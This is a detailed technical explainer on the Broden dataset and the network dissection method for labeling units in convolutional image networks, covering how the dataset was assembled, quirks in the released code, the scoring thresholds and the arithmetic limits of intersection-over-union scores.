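# Broden and densely annotated image datasets as the vocabulary for labeling neurons in vision networks

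## Naming a network's units by matching them to annotated images

Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, is a collection of annotated photographs that researchers use to name the units inside image-recognition networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT introduced it in *Network Dissection* (2017), merging five existing datasets to cover 1,197 visual concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colors. Their procedure, also called network dissection, compares each unit with every concept and names the unit after the best match, provided the match is good enough. The concepts therefore act as a vocabulary that limits which names a unit can get. *Hide and Seek* (2026) still draws its concepts from a repackaged version of Broden, with 143 remaining after a check led to the removal of 27 that were wrongly annotated.

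### Units, activation maps and masks

A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers. In each layer, small blocks of learned weights, called filters, slide across the layer's input. Desai and Li (2025), in lecture slides from the University of Washington, use the example of a 32 by 32 pixel color image and a 5 by 5 pixel filter that spans all three color channels. At each position, the filter multiplies its 75 weights by the 75 numbers underneath, sums the products and adds a constant to produce a single number. The filter fits at 28 positions across and 28 down, so it produces a 28 by 28 grid of numbers, called the activation map. The filter and its map together make up one unit, also called a neuron or a channel. Filters in later layers slide over the maps from the previous layer, so they can respond to more complicated patterns than an edge or a patch of color.

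A standard example is a unit that responds to table lamps. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied a copy of AlexNet, an eight-layer network from 2012, that had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units, each with an activation map of 13 by 13 values. MIT CSAIL, where the work took place, lists unit 13 of this layer under "lamps" on its project page. If the input is a bedroom with a lamp on the nightstand, the few of the unit's 169 values that lie over the lamp are high and the rest are low.

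This network was trained on photographs that each had one scene label, with no lamps outlined or named. A unit that responds to lamps is still useful to it, because lamps help to tell one kind of room from another. Zhou and colleagues counted how many units responded to each kind of object. The counts had a correlation of 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for recognizing a scene, and 0.54 with how often the object occurred.

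To compare a unit with something a person has outlined, such as a lamp, researchers turn both into masks, which mark each pixel of the image "yes" or "no". The person's mask is "yes" inside the lamp's outline. To make the unit's mask, they enlarge its 13 by 13 grid of activations to the size of the image and keep the pixels where the activation exceeds a high cut-off. This mask is a blob because each value in the grid summarizes a sizeable piece of the image. In the 2014 study, the group measured the size of that piece by covering small patches in about 5,000 variants of each image and recording when the activation changed. For the pooled output of the last convolutional layer, the piece was about 72 pixels wide, compared with the 195 that the architecture would allow.

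### Descriptions written by people

Before 2017, researchers found out what a unit responds to by looking at the images that activated it most. Zhou and colleagues turned this into a protocol. For each unit, they took the top 60 images, cut them down to the active regions, and showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers described the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the theme in one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colors to scenes. As a check, the researchers planted three images on which the unit's response was strongly negative, and workers could not submit the task unless they marked these as misfits. A unit's precision was the share of images that fit the description. In each layer, around 60% of the units had a precision above 75%, the threshold the group set for further analysis.

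The workers could write whatever they liked, because the group thought a fixed dictionary might bias the answers or hide interesting properties. The free descriptions revealed fine distinctions. Six units responded to lamps, each to a particular type of lamp, and nine responded to people at different scales or doing different things.

Labeling units by hand took too much labor. AlexNet's five convolutional layers hold 1,376 units, so having one worker label each unit once requires more than 80,000 image judgments, and the work must be repeated for the next network. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) called human evaluation "not scalable" to networks the size of ResNet, a much deeper design, in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the longer version of the Broden paper. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba found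 858 object detectors in just the last convolutional layer of a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. Bau's group also wanted to compare about two dozen networks, along with snapshots taken during training.

Comparison was the harder obstacle, I think it fair to say of the method, because more money would not have removed it.

Two people can describe the same unit in different words and both be right. A person described one conv4 unit as "horizontal lines", while network dissection later labeled it "crosswalk". Another unit was "windows" to a person and "chequered" in network dissection. To count which kinds of object their units covered, Zhou and colleagues had to map the workers' tags by hand onto the categories of SUN, an annotated scene database. Their precision figure also came only from images that strongly activated the unit, so it did not account for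 lamps that the lamp unit missed.

### The three steps of network dissection

Bau and colleagues replaced the free description with a fixed list and the human judge with a calculation. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Collect a broad set of visual concepts that people have labeled in images. This is Broden.
2. Run the network on all these images and record the activation map of every unit. The network needs no further training.
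3. Measure how well each unit matches each concept.

The third step measures how well the unit outlines each concept. For unit 13 and "lamp", the score is the area where the unit's mask overlaps the annotators' lamp masks across the dataset, divided by the total area that either covers (intersection over union, or IoU). The score now drops both when the unit misses lamps and when it activates on other things. After the same calculation for every other concept, the unit takes the name of the highest-scoring one if that score exceeds 0.04, and stays unlabeled otherwise.

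People still do the naming in this scheme, but they label the images once, and any number of networks can reuse those labels. The drawback is that a unit can only be given a label that is already in the dataset. The 2014 study was designed to avoid this restriction by having workers look at 60 pictures and come up with their own phrase.

### Why the annotation goes down to the pixel

Listing the things in each photograph would take far less work than outlining them, but a list would often fail to show which of two candidate names fits a unit. Lamps and beds appear in the same bedrooms, so a unit that responds to beds would also be active in many of the images tagged "lamp". Only the position of the activity shows which of the two the unit responds to. The problem is acute in crowded scenes. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) report in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*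 that images in ADE20K, the source of most of Broden's scene, object and part labels, contain an average of 10.5 object classes each. Broden makes exceptions for scenes and textures, whose labels apply to whole images.

Some later evidence suggests that location helps. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares network dissection with CLIP-Dissect, which names units using a model of images and text, without outlines. Network dissection gave more stable names across 100 random resamplings of the images, and the paper suggests this may be because network dissection uses location. CLIP-Dissect gave more varied names. Some were oddly abstract for a visual unit, such as "bibliographic", but others captured concepts that network dissection missed, such as "birding".

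Outlining objects in images is slow. *What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) estimates the annotation time for PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 object classes. Noting which classes are present takes 20 seconds per image, at one second per class. Full outlines take 239.7 seconds per image, with 18.5 seconds to rule out the absent classes and 79 seconds for each of the 2.8 objects in an average image. A typical indoor scene has 23 objects, so outlining them all takes tens of minutes.

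*Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020) gives Google Cloud's list price at the time as $0.87 per outlined segment, falling to $0.85 after the first 50,000 in a month. ADE20K has about 25,000 images with about 29 segments each. At those rates, outlining every segment once would have cost over $600,000, not including the cost of having a second worker check the outlines.

Hired annotators might not have produced the same dataset. Zhou and colleagues relied on a single expert annotator, who kept a growing dictionary of names to use the same word for the same thing. When they gave 20 of the images to two outside annotators with prior experience, the two marked an average of 16 segments per image, compared with the expert's 29. Most of the disagreement between the expert and the better outside annotator came from objects that the outside annotator had left out.

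### Unlabeled and uninterpretable

A unit may remain unnamed because it responds to nothing that a person could put into words, or because it responds to something ordinary for which Broden has no label. The score is low in both cases, so the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Bau and colleagues warned that a unit matching a concept people would understand, but which Broden lacks, "will not score well for interpretability". They define interpretability as alignment with a set of human-interpretable concepts, so by their definition an unlabeled unit is uninterpretable relative to that set. "Unlabeled" is the safer word for the result, because "uninterpretable" ordinarily means that nobody could make sense of the unit, and the measurement does not support that claim.

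Bau and colleagues asked human raters whether network dissection's names for AlexNet units were good descriptions, using only units for which raters had already accepted a description written by a person. The raters accepted 71% of the names in conv5 but only 37% in the first layer. A second group of raters endorsed 82% of the human descriptions for the same first-layer units. Bau and colleagues attributed the low figure to Broden's color and texture words, which were adequate for only a minority of first-layer units.

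The longer paper by Zhou and colleagues gives examples of concepts the vocabulary lacks. "The corner of a room" is hard to name and has no entry. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools is too specific for the available labels, because it covers little of each chair and so overlaps only slightly with "chair". They also list reasons a unit may fail to match a label that a larger vocabulary would not fix. Several units may represent a concept jointly, so that none of them matches it alone, and a unit's enlarged map may be a few pixels away from the thing it responds to. Units that respond to more than one concept are also hard to label. One unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, was active on both horses and dogs. *Net2Vec* (2018) examines whether one filter ever encodes one concept fully and exclusively, because single AlexNet filters are activated by a variety of images.

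Human inspection does not settle every case. In their 2014 study, Zhou and colleagues found 115 units in the last pooled layer that did not detect objects. They could not tell whether learning was incomplete in those units or whether the units had learned textures and parts that complement the objects.

The gaps in an annotated vocabulary are unlikely to be random. In *Notes on image annotation* (Barriuso and Torralba, 2012), Adela Barriuso, later a co-author of the ADE20K paper, describes outlining more than 250,000 objects, mostly for the SUN database. She writes that she generally skipped pictures that looked difficult, and that her main difficulty was not knowing what objects were called. Laboratories were among the hardest scenes. Some of ADE20K's photographs come from SUN, though the ADE20K paper does not report how many pictures its annotator skipped. If difficult pictures were also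 skipped for ADE20K, things without an everyday name would be rarer in the annotations than in the world.

The difficulty grows for specialized networks. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that predefined concepts are restrictive when the relevant cues are local, specific to a dataset or not fully known in advance. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) argues that network dissection's dependence on manual annotation limits how far it can scale and generalize, a problem close to the one the method was meant to solve.

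Bau and colleagues planned to add more kinds of concept to Broden, but each new concept takes considerable work to annotate. An object concept in Broden has 491 example images on average, and outlining the object once in each, at 79 seconds per outline, would take about eleven hours. Someone also has to check the remaining images for the concept, because an unmarked room corner, for example, would lower the score of a unit that responds to room corners. At one second per image, this check would take another seven hours for ADE20K alone.

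## How Broden was assembled from five image datasets

Bau and colleagues built Broden by merging five image datasets that other people had already annotated, since drawing new outlines is slow. They also computed color labels from the pixels. They needed several datasets because each specializes in a few kinds of label, and they wanted to compare units with both simple concepts, such as colors, and complex ones, such as objects. The merged dataset has about 63,000 images.

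Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) describe the merge in a single paragraph of their paper. The code they released with it contains the word lists and lookup rules, some of which affect what a label means.

### What each source contributes

ADE20K supplies all of Broden's scene labels, and both it and the two Pascal datasets supply object and part labels. Broden uses the July 2016 release, which has about 22,000 photographs of indoor and outdoor places. A single expert outlined what is in them. Object and part labels apply to individual pixels, while a scene label applies to the whole photograph. A part can have parts of its own, such as the knob on a cupboard door, so the code reads a stack of part maps for each photograph.

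Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part annotate the same set of about 10,000 Flickr photographs from the 2010 edition of PASCAL VOC. Pascal-Context goes beyond VOC's 20 object classes to label the rest of each picture, including backgrounds such as sky and grass, and Broden takes object labels from it. Pascal-Part divides the VOC objects into parts, such as a cat's ears and legs, and Broden takes part labels from it. Both datasets label individual pixels, so the same pixel can have an object name from one and a part name from the other.

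OpenSurfaces supplies the materials. It has about 25,000 photographs, mostly of interiors, in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk outlined surfaces and labeled what they were made of. Its files also name objects and types of room, but Broden's class table lists it as a source only for materials. Each of the 32 materials appears in 1,703 images on average, for a total of about 54,500 image-material pairs, or roughly two materials per photograph. This coverage is thin, since a typical kitchen has more than two materials. According to a comment in the code, some OpenSurfaces images have no labels at all.

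The Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) supplies the textures. It contains 5,640 images found by searching the web for 47 adjectives, such as "striped" and "chequered", with 120 images for each. Mechanical Turk workers checked the images, and each label applies to a whole image. Broden's class table gives 140 images per texture instead of 120 because the code reads DTD's file of joint annotations, in which one image can have several textures. A picture that is both "striped" and "woven" counts for both.

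Apart from color, each photograph has only the kinds of label that its source dataset provides. If an OpenSurfaces photograph shows a lamp, annotators may have outlined its base as metal, but Broden has no "lamp" mask for that photograph. The striped curtains in an ADE20K bedroom have no texture label. Broden's labels are therefore dense within each source but have large gaps across sources. The scoring step has to account for these gaps, or it would penalize a lamp unit for responding to unlabeled lamps.

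### Naming the color of every pixel

Broden's color labels were not annotated by hand but based on work from 2009, in which Joost van de Weijer and colleagues used Google Images to estimate how people name colors. For every RGB value, a mixture of red, green and blue, they gave a probability for each of eleven names: black, blue, brown, grey, green, orange, pink, purple, red, white and yellow.

Bau and colleagues turned these probabilities into a lookup table. A pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, each from 0 to 255. The code divides each value by 8 and discards the remainder, which leaves 32 levels per channel and 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 cells. Each cell holds the most probable name for the colors inside it, and every pixel in that cell gets that name. A turquoise pixel is labeled "blue" or "green" depending on which name is slightly more probable, and the label doesn't show that the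 two were close.

The lookup uses only the pixel's own value, so it can label a white wall in shadow "grey", although a person in the room would call it white. The color masks therefore describe the light that reached the camera, which is also all the network receives.

The function that names the colors has an optional cut-off for ignoring colors that cover little of an image. The code sets it to zero, so a color is labeled even if it covers only a few scattered pixels. Most photographs contain a little of nearly every color, including purple, which helps to explain why the average color appears in 59,250 images, about 94% of the dataset.

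### Merging the names

The sources use different words for the same thing, and sometimes the same word for different things. Bau and colleagues wanted every class to correspond to one English word. Their merge works roughly as follows:

1. List all the names that a source gives for a class. ADE20K separates alternative names with commas, and OpenSurfaces separates them with slashes.
2. Put the preferred everyday name first, and drop distinctions of position such as "left" and "top".
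3. Remove names that would cause confusion with another class.
4. Join classes that share a name.
5. Drop every label that has fewer than 10 images.

The preferred names come from a table of about 70 entries in a file called synonym.py. It replaces "aeroplane" with "airplane", "kerb" with "curb" and "pail" with "bucket". According to a comment in the file, the programmer went through candidate pairs by hand and kept those that seemed unambiguously the same, so another person might have kept a slightly different set.

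The same table removes "left" and "right" from arms, feet, hands, legs and shoulders, and "person" from the names of body parts. For example, if a source calls a class "person arm", the code looks up that name, puts "arm" at the front of the class's list of names, and then removes "person arm" as a name that should not appear beside "arm". Only "arm" is left, so the class is merged with every other class of that name. As a result, a unit's label can't distinguish a person's arm from any other arm.

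Confusing synonyms have to be removed because they can merge unrelated concepts. ADE20K's alternatives for "toilet" include "can", and the table of preferred names shortens "tin can" to "can". Without an exclusion, toilets and tin cans would become one concept, and a unit that responded to toilets would score lower for every tin can it missed. The code therefore forbids "can" as a name for a toilet. The paper reports 29 such exclusions and gives "machine" for "car" as its example. Others forbid "pot" for "flowerpot", "mouse" for "computer mouse" and "wheel" for "bicycle".

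Each exclusion applies to a pair of names, so several of the 29 words still appear in Broden. For example, "wheel" is not allowed as a name for a bicycle but can still name a wheel. The programmer found the problem pairs by joining ADE20K with OpenSurfaces and checking the resulting aliases, and could have missed confusions that arise only with another dataset.

At least one renaming rule fails because of a typo. ADE20K's label for windows is "windowpane", according to a comment, and the entry next to it is supposed to change this to "window". But the entry is spelled "windopane", so it never matches. The label "windowpane" on a unit therefore probably just means "window", and isn't evidence that the unit distinguishes the glass from the frame.

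The last step removes rare labels. It drops a class with nine images, however clearly the annotators outlined it. The 468 remaining scene classes average 38 images each, or about 17,800 photographs in total. ADE20K gives each photograph at most one scene, so around 4,400 of its 22,000 photographs, or one in five, have no scene name in Broden. Some of these show scenes that are too rare, and ADE20K had marked others as unlabeled.

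### One pixel on a black cat

Bau and colleagues illustrate the result with a pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg". Broden drops "left" and "front" because it does not distinguish left from right or front from back. The pixel is then labeled both "cat" and "leg", and each of these labels covers examples from all the sources.

The color label comes from the pixel's own red, green and blue values. Suppose they are 20, 18 and 22. Dividing each by 8 and discarding the remainder gives 2, 2 and 2. That cell is close to the black corner of the table, and the pixel is labeled "black". It now has three labels, "cat", "leg" and "black", and counts toward the masks of all three.

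Broden has no mask for "cat's leg", although the original annotation contained that information, and the "leg" mask takes in human legs as well.

### How many concepts, and how many images for each

The table gives the number of classes in each category and the average number of images per class, as Bau and colleagues report them.

| Category | Classes | Sources | Label applies to | Average images per class |
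|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | whole image | 38 |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | pixels | 491 |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | pixels | 854 |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | pixels | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | DTD | whole image | 140 |
| Color | 11 | computed | pixels | 59,250 |

The class counts add up to 1,376, which is 179 more than the 1,197 segmentation tasks the paper describes. Zhou and colleagues also give 1,197 as the total number of classes, in a note under the same table. The most likely explanation is that some words belong to two categories, so they appear twice in the table but only once in the total.

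In Broden, the same label can belong to more than one category. ADE20K's objects and parts take their names from one shared list, so "door" can be an object in a photograph of a hallway and a part in a photograph of a car. Materials can overlap with objects in the same way, as "carpet" or "paper" might. The code therefore has a function for labels found in several categories, which treats the category where the label has the greatest coverage as the primary one.

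Scenes and colors cannot contribute to the overlap because the code adds "-s" to every scene name and "-c" to every color name, which keeps the color orange apart from the fruit. All 179 repetitions would have to come from objects, parts, materials and textures. Even if every material and texture name were also the name of an object or part, that would account for only 79 repetitions (32 + 47), so at least 100 of the 234 part names would also have to be object names. That is a high share, though plausible with a shared list of names. Counting the entries in the dataset's own label list would show whether the overlap is this large.

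Each word therefore appears under only one category in a results file. If "door" has more coverage as an object, the results list every door unit as an object detector, including a unit that responds mainly to car doors. The plotting scripts also remove the "-s" and "-c" endings before printing a name, so a reader needs the category column to tell whether "orange" means a color.

The averages don't show how few images many classes have. Given these averages and the minimum of 10 images per class, at least 320 of the 468 scenes must have fewer than 100 images, and at least 300 of the 584 object classes must have fewer than 1,000. The true numbers are probably higher, because a few things, such as walls and skies, appear in a great many photographs and raise the average. A few unusual pictures could considerably change the score for a scene with 12 photographs, even though it looks as precise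 in a table of results as the score for "lamp".

### Merging by name or by relabeling

Broden's merge assumes that two classes with the same name are the same class. But in *The Missing Link*, Uijlings, Mensink and Ferrari point out that datasets differ in their wording, their visual definitions of classes, and their instructions to annotators. Two labels from different datasets may mean the same thing, one may include the other, they may overlap, or they may be unrelated. Uijlings and colleagues look for ways to identify these relations automatically.

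If one dataset includes the frame in "window" and another outlines only the glass, merging by name puts both kinds of mask under one label, and no unit can then match all the masks well. The exclusions in Broden's code catch words with two meanings, such as "can", but not words that two datasets use in the same sense while outlining the object differently.

MSeg, a composite segmentation dataset from 2020, took a more laborious approach. Where the merged taxonomies conflicted, annotators went back to the images and relabeled more than 220,000 object masks in more than 80,000 images. The goal was to train a single segmentation model on all the sources together, and a model cannot learn a consistent class from contradictory masks.

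Broden's makers had less reason to make the masks consistent, because they did not train anything on them and wanted as many names as possible. MSeg ended up with 194 categories, about a sixth of Broden's total. For labeling units, I would still take the wider vocabulary, because a missing concept rules out the label altogether. A slightly inconsistent mask lowers a unit's score, which can leave the unit unlabeled if it is near the threshold.

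### Builds, files and availability

Broden comes in three versions, with images 224, 227 or 384 pixels wide. The choice depends on the network, since AlexNet takes 227-pixel images and VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet take 224-pixel images. The 227-pixel download takes up about 1 GB.

Each build has an index file that lists the images, and the code loads a separate entry for each category of label in an image. The scene label is a single number for the whole image, and the texture labels are a short list of such numbers. Object labels are a grid with one number per position, and part labels can be several overlaid grids. The grids can be coarser than the photographs. Comments in the code describe label grids of 192 by 192, half the width of the images in the largest build. At that scale, a lamp cord or a chair leg may be only a pixel or two wide.

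The images are also split into training and validation sets. The standard script for network dissection runs on both, which is reasonable because the method learns nothing from the labels. *Net2Vec*, whose code is a fork of this repository, uses the labels to learn how to combine filters to match a concept, so it has to be tested on images it did not learn from. It uses the same data, so Broden's merging decisions also affect its results.

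Most people who use the method today would start from CSAILVision's *NetDissect-Lite*, a shorter version of the original code from the same MIT group. The original is written for Python 2, takes about 40 minutes to process the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, and produces 1.5 GB of intermediate files. The lighter version runs on Python 3.6 and takes about 20 minutes for the small ResNet-18. According to its documentation, its results differ slightly from the original's because it enlarges the activation maps with a faster function. A unit with an IoU just above 0.04 in one version could therefore fall just below it in the other, so comparisons of detector counts across papers are more reliable when the papers used the same version.

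The Broden download may no longer work. At least one user has reported being unable to open the project website or the archive of the 224-pixel build. The code for *CLIP dissect* includes its own download script, but it is based on the one in *NetDissect-Lite*, so it may depend on the same server.

The remaining option is to rebuild the dataset with a script called makebroden.sh, which downloads the original collections and merges them again at all three sizes. All seven downloads, from servers at several universities and Amazon's cloud storage, have to work. The script also requires particular releases: ADE20K from July 2016, version 1.0.1 of DTD, the first release of OpenSurfaces and the VOC photographs from May 2010. Substituting a newer ADE20K could change the class names and push some classes above or below the 10-image minimum, in which case the vocabulary would no longer match the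 one used for the published labels.

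## Scoring a unit against every label

Researchers name a unit by counting pixels, using two cutoffs. Only the highest 0.5% of the unit's activations count as strong, and the best concept's IoU must exceed 0.04. Bau and colleagues chose both values in 2017, and later researchers have often kept them. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey, Brown and colleagues used the same values on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from the same year.

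### From activations to a mask

Activations have no common scale. A value of 20 may be routine for one unit and exceptional for another, so Bau and colleagues give each unit k its own threshold, T_k. They collect the unit's activations a_k at every position of its activation map, over all the images in Broden, and set T_k so that

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005

A conv5 unit in AlexNet has 169 positions per image, so it has about 10.6 million activations over Broden's 63,000 images. About 53,000 of them exceed the threshold T_k, an average of less than one per image. If a lamp unit exceeded T_k at ten positions in each photograph of a lamp, those activations would all fall in about 5,300 photographs, and its mask would be empty in the others. If each image had its own threshold instead, the mask would cover part of every photograph, even those without lamps.

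Bilinear interpolation then enlarges the activation map to the size of the annotation mask, producing a map S_k(x) for image x. It places each value at the center of the image region that the value summarizes and gives the pixels in between a weighted average of the four nearest values. The unit's mask M_k(x) contains the pixels where S_k(x) ≥ T_k.

The code that Bau and colleagues released uses ">" where the paper has "≥", which makes a large difference for some units. Many layers replace negative outputs with zero. If a unit in such a layer is active at fewer than 0.5% of positions, its T_k is zero. Its mask would then cover every pixel of every image with "≥", but only the pixels with some activation with ">". Anyone who reimplements the method should therefore use ">". The 0.5% setting is also worth checking, because the main script uses 0.005 but the labeling program, labelprobe.py,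 defaults to 0.01 when run on its own.

Zhou and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.25% to 4%. With a threshold tighter than 0.5%, they identified fewer objects because the small masks missed some of them. With a looser one, more units received general labels such as colors, textures and large regions. One unit responded to paintings and another to horses, but at loose thresholds the best label for both was "brown".

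### Intersection over union

For unit k and concept c, with L_c(x) as the annotators' mask for c in image x, the score is

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The vertical bars stand for the number of pixels, and each sum runs over images. The code computes the denominator by adding the unit's pixels to the concept's pixels and subtracting the shared ones, which it would otherwise count twice.

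Adding up the intersections and unions over all images before dividing gives large instances more weight. Suppose one photograph has a lamp of 900 pixels, and the unit's mask covers 450 of them and nothing else. A second photograph has a lamp of 100 pixels, and the mask is empty. The score over both is 450/1,000 = 0.45, whereas the average of the per-image scores is (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25. *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models* (2021) applies network dissection to chest X-rays and keeps the 0.04 cutoff, but it uses an average IoU, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from Broden.

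IoU divides by the union to penalize concepts that are too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a unit that is active only on pets. Recall, here the share of the unit's activity that the concept covers, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", but IoU is perfect only for "pet" because the other animals enlarge the union. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes a similar bias in an intersection-based score, which favors large concepts that cover all of the unit's activity, even when that activity covers only a tiny fraction of the concept. Newer methods that combine several concepts into a label, such as the one in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), still search for the highest IoU.

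The score covers the whole dataset, so it can disagree with the impression from a unit's top images. Zhou and colleagues found a weighted combination of units whose top images consistently showed heads, but it detected heads less well, as measured by IoU, than those images suggested. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) gives an example in which IoU looks less reliable. For one unit in a ResNet-18, ocean scenes were among the nine most activating images, but the IoU for "ocean" was 0. The unit's high-scoring concepts included "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", which don't look much alike. This may be partly because a few top images add little to a sum over thousands. The paper instead ranks concepts by AUC, the probability that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it.

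### Which images enter the sums

The sums for each concept include only images with at least one label from the same category. For example, the score for "lamp" uses images with some object label, and the score for "striped" uses images with some texture label.

This rule compensates for the fact that Broden's sources don't all label the same kinds of concepts. Suppose a lamp unit has 3,000 active pixels in images with object labels and another 2,000 in OpenSurfaces photographs, which have no lamp masks in Broden. The annotated lamps cover 4,000 pixels, and the unit is active on 2,000 of them. Over all images, the IoU would be 2,000/(5,000 + 4,000 − 2,000) = 0.29. Over only the images with object labels, it is 2,000/(3,000 + 4,000 − 2,000) = 0.40.

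The sums include images that have object labels but no lamp. If the lamp unit is active on a white bowl in such an image, those pixels rightly enlarge the union and lower the score.

The rule works on whole images, so it doesn't correct for every missing label. A photograph of a cat from Pascal-Part has part labels and therefore counts for every part concept, including "knob". But Pascal-Part labels the parts of only 20 object classes, and drawers are not among them, so a knob unit that is active on a drawer behind the cat gets a lower score for a correct response. The code has an option for a finer correction that ignores pixels with no label in the category. It is off by default because, according to a comment in the code, "This does not work that well".

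### From the best score to a label

The code finds the highest-scoring concept in each of the six categories and labels the unit with only the best of those six, even if several exceed 0.04. A unit labeled "lamp" may therefore have scored almost as well for a material or a scene. The results file lists the best concept per category, along with the pixel counts for the concept's mask, the unit's mask and their overlap, so a reader can find close runners-up and recompute each score.

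The results file gives every unit a label, however low its score, because the scripts apply the 0.04 cutoff only later, when they make the report and graphs. A unit listed as "lamp" with a score of 0.01 therefore counts as unlabeled. The results file numbers units from 1, but the image files for the units are numbered from 0.

Bau and colleagues do not derive the 0.04 cutoff. They report that other cutoffs change how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. The chest X-ray paper makes a similar point, that comparing models matters more than the count itself. This supports comparisons between networks but gives little evidence about whether any single label is right.

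*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls the cutoff "surprisingly low" and objects that even in ResNet only a small fraction of units exceeds it. The second objection is hard to reconcile with the results of Zhou, Bau and Torralba, who counted 858 object detectors among the 2,048 units (about 42%) in a ResNet's last convolutional layer.

If the unit's mask and the concept's mask are the same size, an IoU of 0.04 requires them to share only 7.7% of their pixels, so more than nine-tenths of the unit's strong activity can lie outside the concept. But 0.04 is still well above chance. A mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels and falls independently of the concept has an expected IoU of about 0.005 at most, whatever the concept's size. The margin is smaller than this eightfold difference suggests, because each unit gets the best of about 1,200 scores and some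 concepts have only a dozen images. A label with an IoU of 0.05 is evidence that the unit has something to do with the concept, but only weak evidence that the concept describes most of what the unit does. Zhou and colleagues report much higher scores for the best detectors, above 0.25 for "bus" and "airplane" in ResNet and DenseNet.

### One unit, two vocabularies

A unit's score depends heavily on the vocabulary. In an invented example, a unit responds to shop windows, and its mask covers 5,000 of the 1,000,000 pixels in the relevant images.

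In one dataset, the closest label for a unit that responds to shop windows is "windowpane". The annotators outlined 60,000 pixels of windowpane, mostly in houses and offices. They treated most shop windows as part of the building, so the unit shares only 1,000 pixels with the label. A second dataset has the label "shop window", which covers 6,000 pixels, and the unit shares 3,000 of them. A third dataset also uses "shop window", but its annotators outlined only half of the shop windows.

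| Available concept | Concept's pixels | Shared pixels | Pixels in either mask | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "windowpane" | 60,000 | 1,000 | 64,000 | 0.016 | unlabeled |
| "shop window", all outlined | 6,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 0.375 | "shop window" |
| "shop window", half outlined | 3,000 | 1,500 | 6,500 | 0.23 | "shop window" |

The unit's activations are the same in every row, yet with "shop window" available it scores higher than many published detectors.

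Missing outlines affect the result less here than the missing word does. With these numbers, the unit would keep its label as long as the annotators had outlined more than about 7% of the shop windows. A weaker match would lose its label with fewer outlines missing. If the unit had started at 0.05 with the same two mask sizes, losing half of the outlines would have lowered its score to 0.034 and removed its label.

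### How the size of a concept limits the score

Even if every shop window had counted as a windowpane and all 5,000 of the unit's pixels had fallen on windowpanes, the IoU would have been only 5,000/60,000 = 0.083, because the concept covers twelve times as many pixels as the unit's mask.

The general limit is a matter of arithmetic and needs no experiment. The shared area cannot be larger than the smaller mask, and the combined area cannot be smaller than the larger mask. Therefore

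IoU ≤ smaller mask / larger mask

The two sides are equal when one mask lies entirely inside the other. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the relevant pixels, a concept can pass the 0.04 cutoff only if it covers more than 0.04 × 0.5% = 0.02% of those pixels and less than 0.5% / 0.04 = 12.5%. These limits hold no matter which pixels the unit is active on.

These are best cases. If only half of the smaller mask lies inside the larger one, the range narrows to between about 0.04% and 6%.

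The range moves with the activation threshold, as the same calculation shows for other settings:

| Share of pixels where the unit is active | Smallest concept that can pass | Largest concept that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.01% | 6.25% |
| 0.5% | 0.02% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 25% |
| 4% | 0.16% | 100% |

#### Common colors

With eleven color names, the average color covers about 9% of the pixels. A unit can reach an IoU of at most 0.055 with such a color, and about three-quarters of its active pixels must have that color for it to pass 0.04. If a color covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no unit can count as a detector for it at the standard settings. A unit that responds only to grey could remain unlabeled because grey is common, while an equally selective unit for purple is labeled.

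This limit on IoU probably explains some of the "brown" labels at loose thresholds. If brown covers 15% of the pixels, its highest possible IoU is 0.033 when the unit is active on 0.5% of them and 0.27 when it is active on 4%. The tight threshold helps more specific concepts partly by limiting how high common colors can score.

The same limit applies to large objects such as walls and skies. Scene labels have a related problem because their masks cover whole images. A unit that is active in every bedroom and nowhere else still scores too low to get the bedroom label if its mask covers only 3% of each bedroom photograph. At higher coverage, scene labels can win more easily than some researchers would like. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) describes how earlier work reduced the number of scene labels with ImRoU, a modified IoU that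 penalizes sparse overlap.

#### Small parts

A part that occurs in one of every twenty relevant images must fill, on average, more than 0.4% of each image it appears in. In a 227-by-227-pixel image, that is about 206 pixels, or a square 14 pixels wide, which is larger than many door knobs.

The threshold T_k makes this worse because it makes every unit active on about 0.5% of the dataset, however rare the thing it responds to. If knobs cover 0.01% of the pixels, at least 98% of a knob unit's mask must fall outside the knobs, partly on the area around each one. Neighboring values in a 13 by 13 activation map are about 17 pixels apart in the image, so one active position typically produces a blob of about 300 pixels. For a knob 3 pixels wide, the best IoU with that blob is around 9/300 = 0.03.

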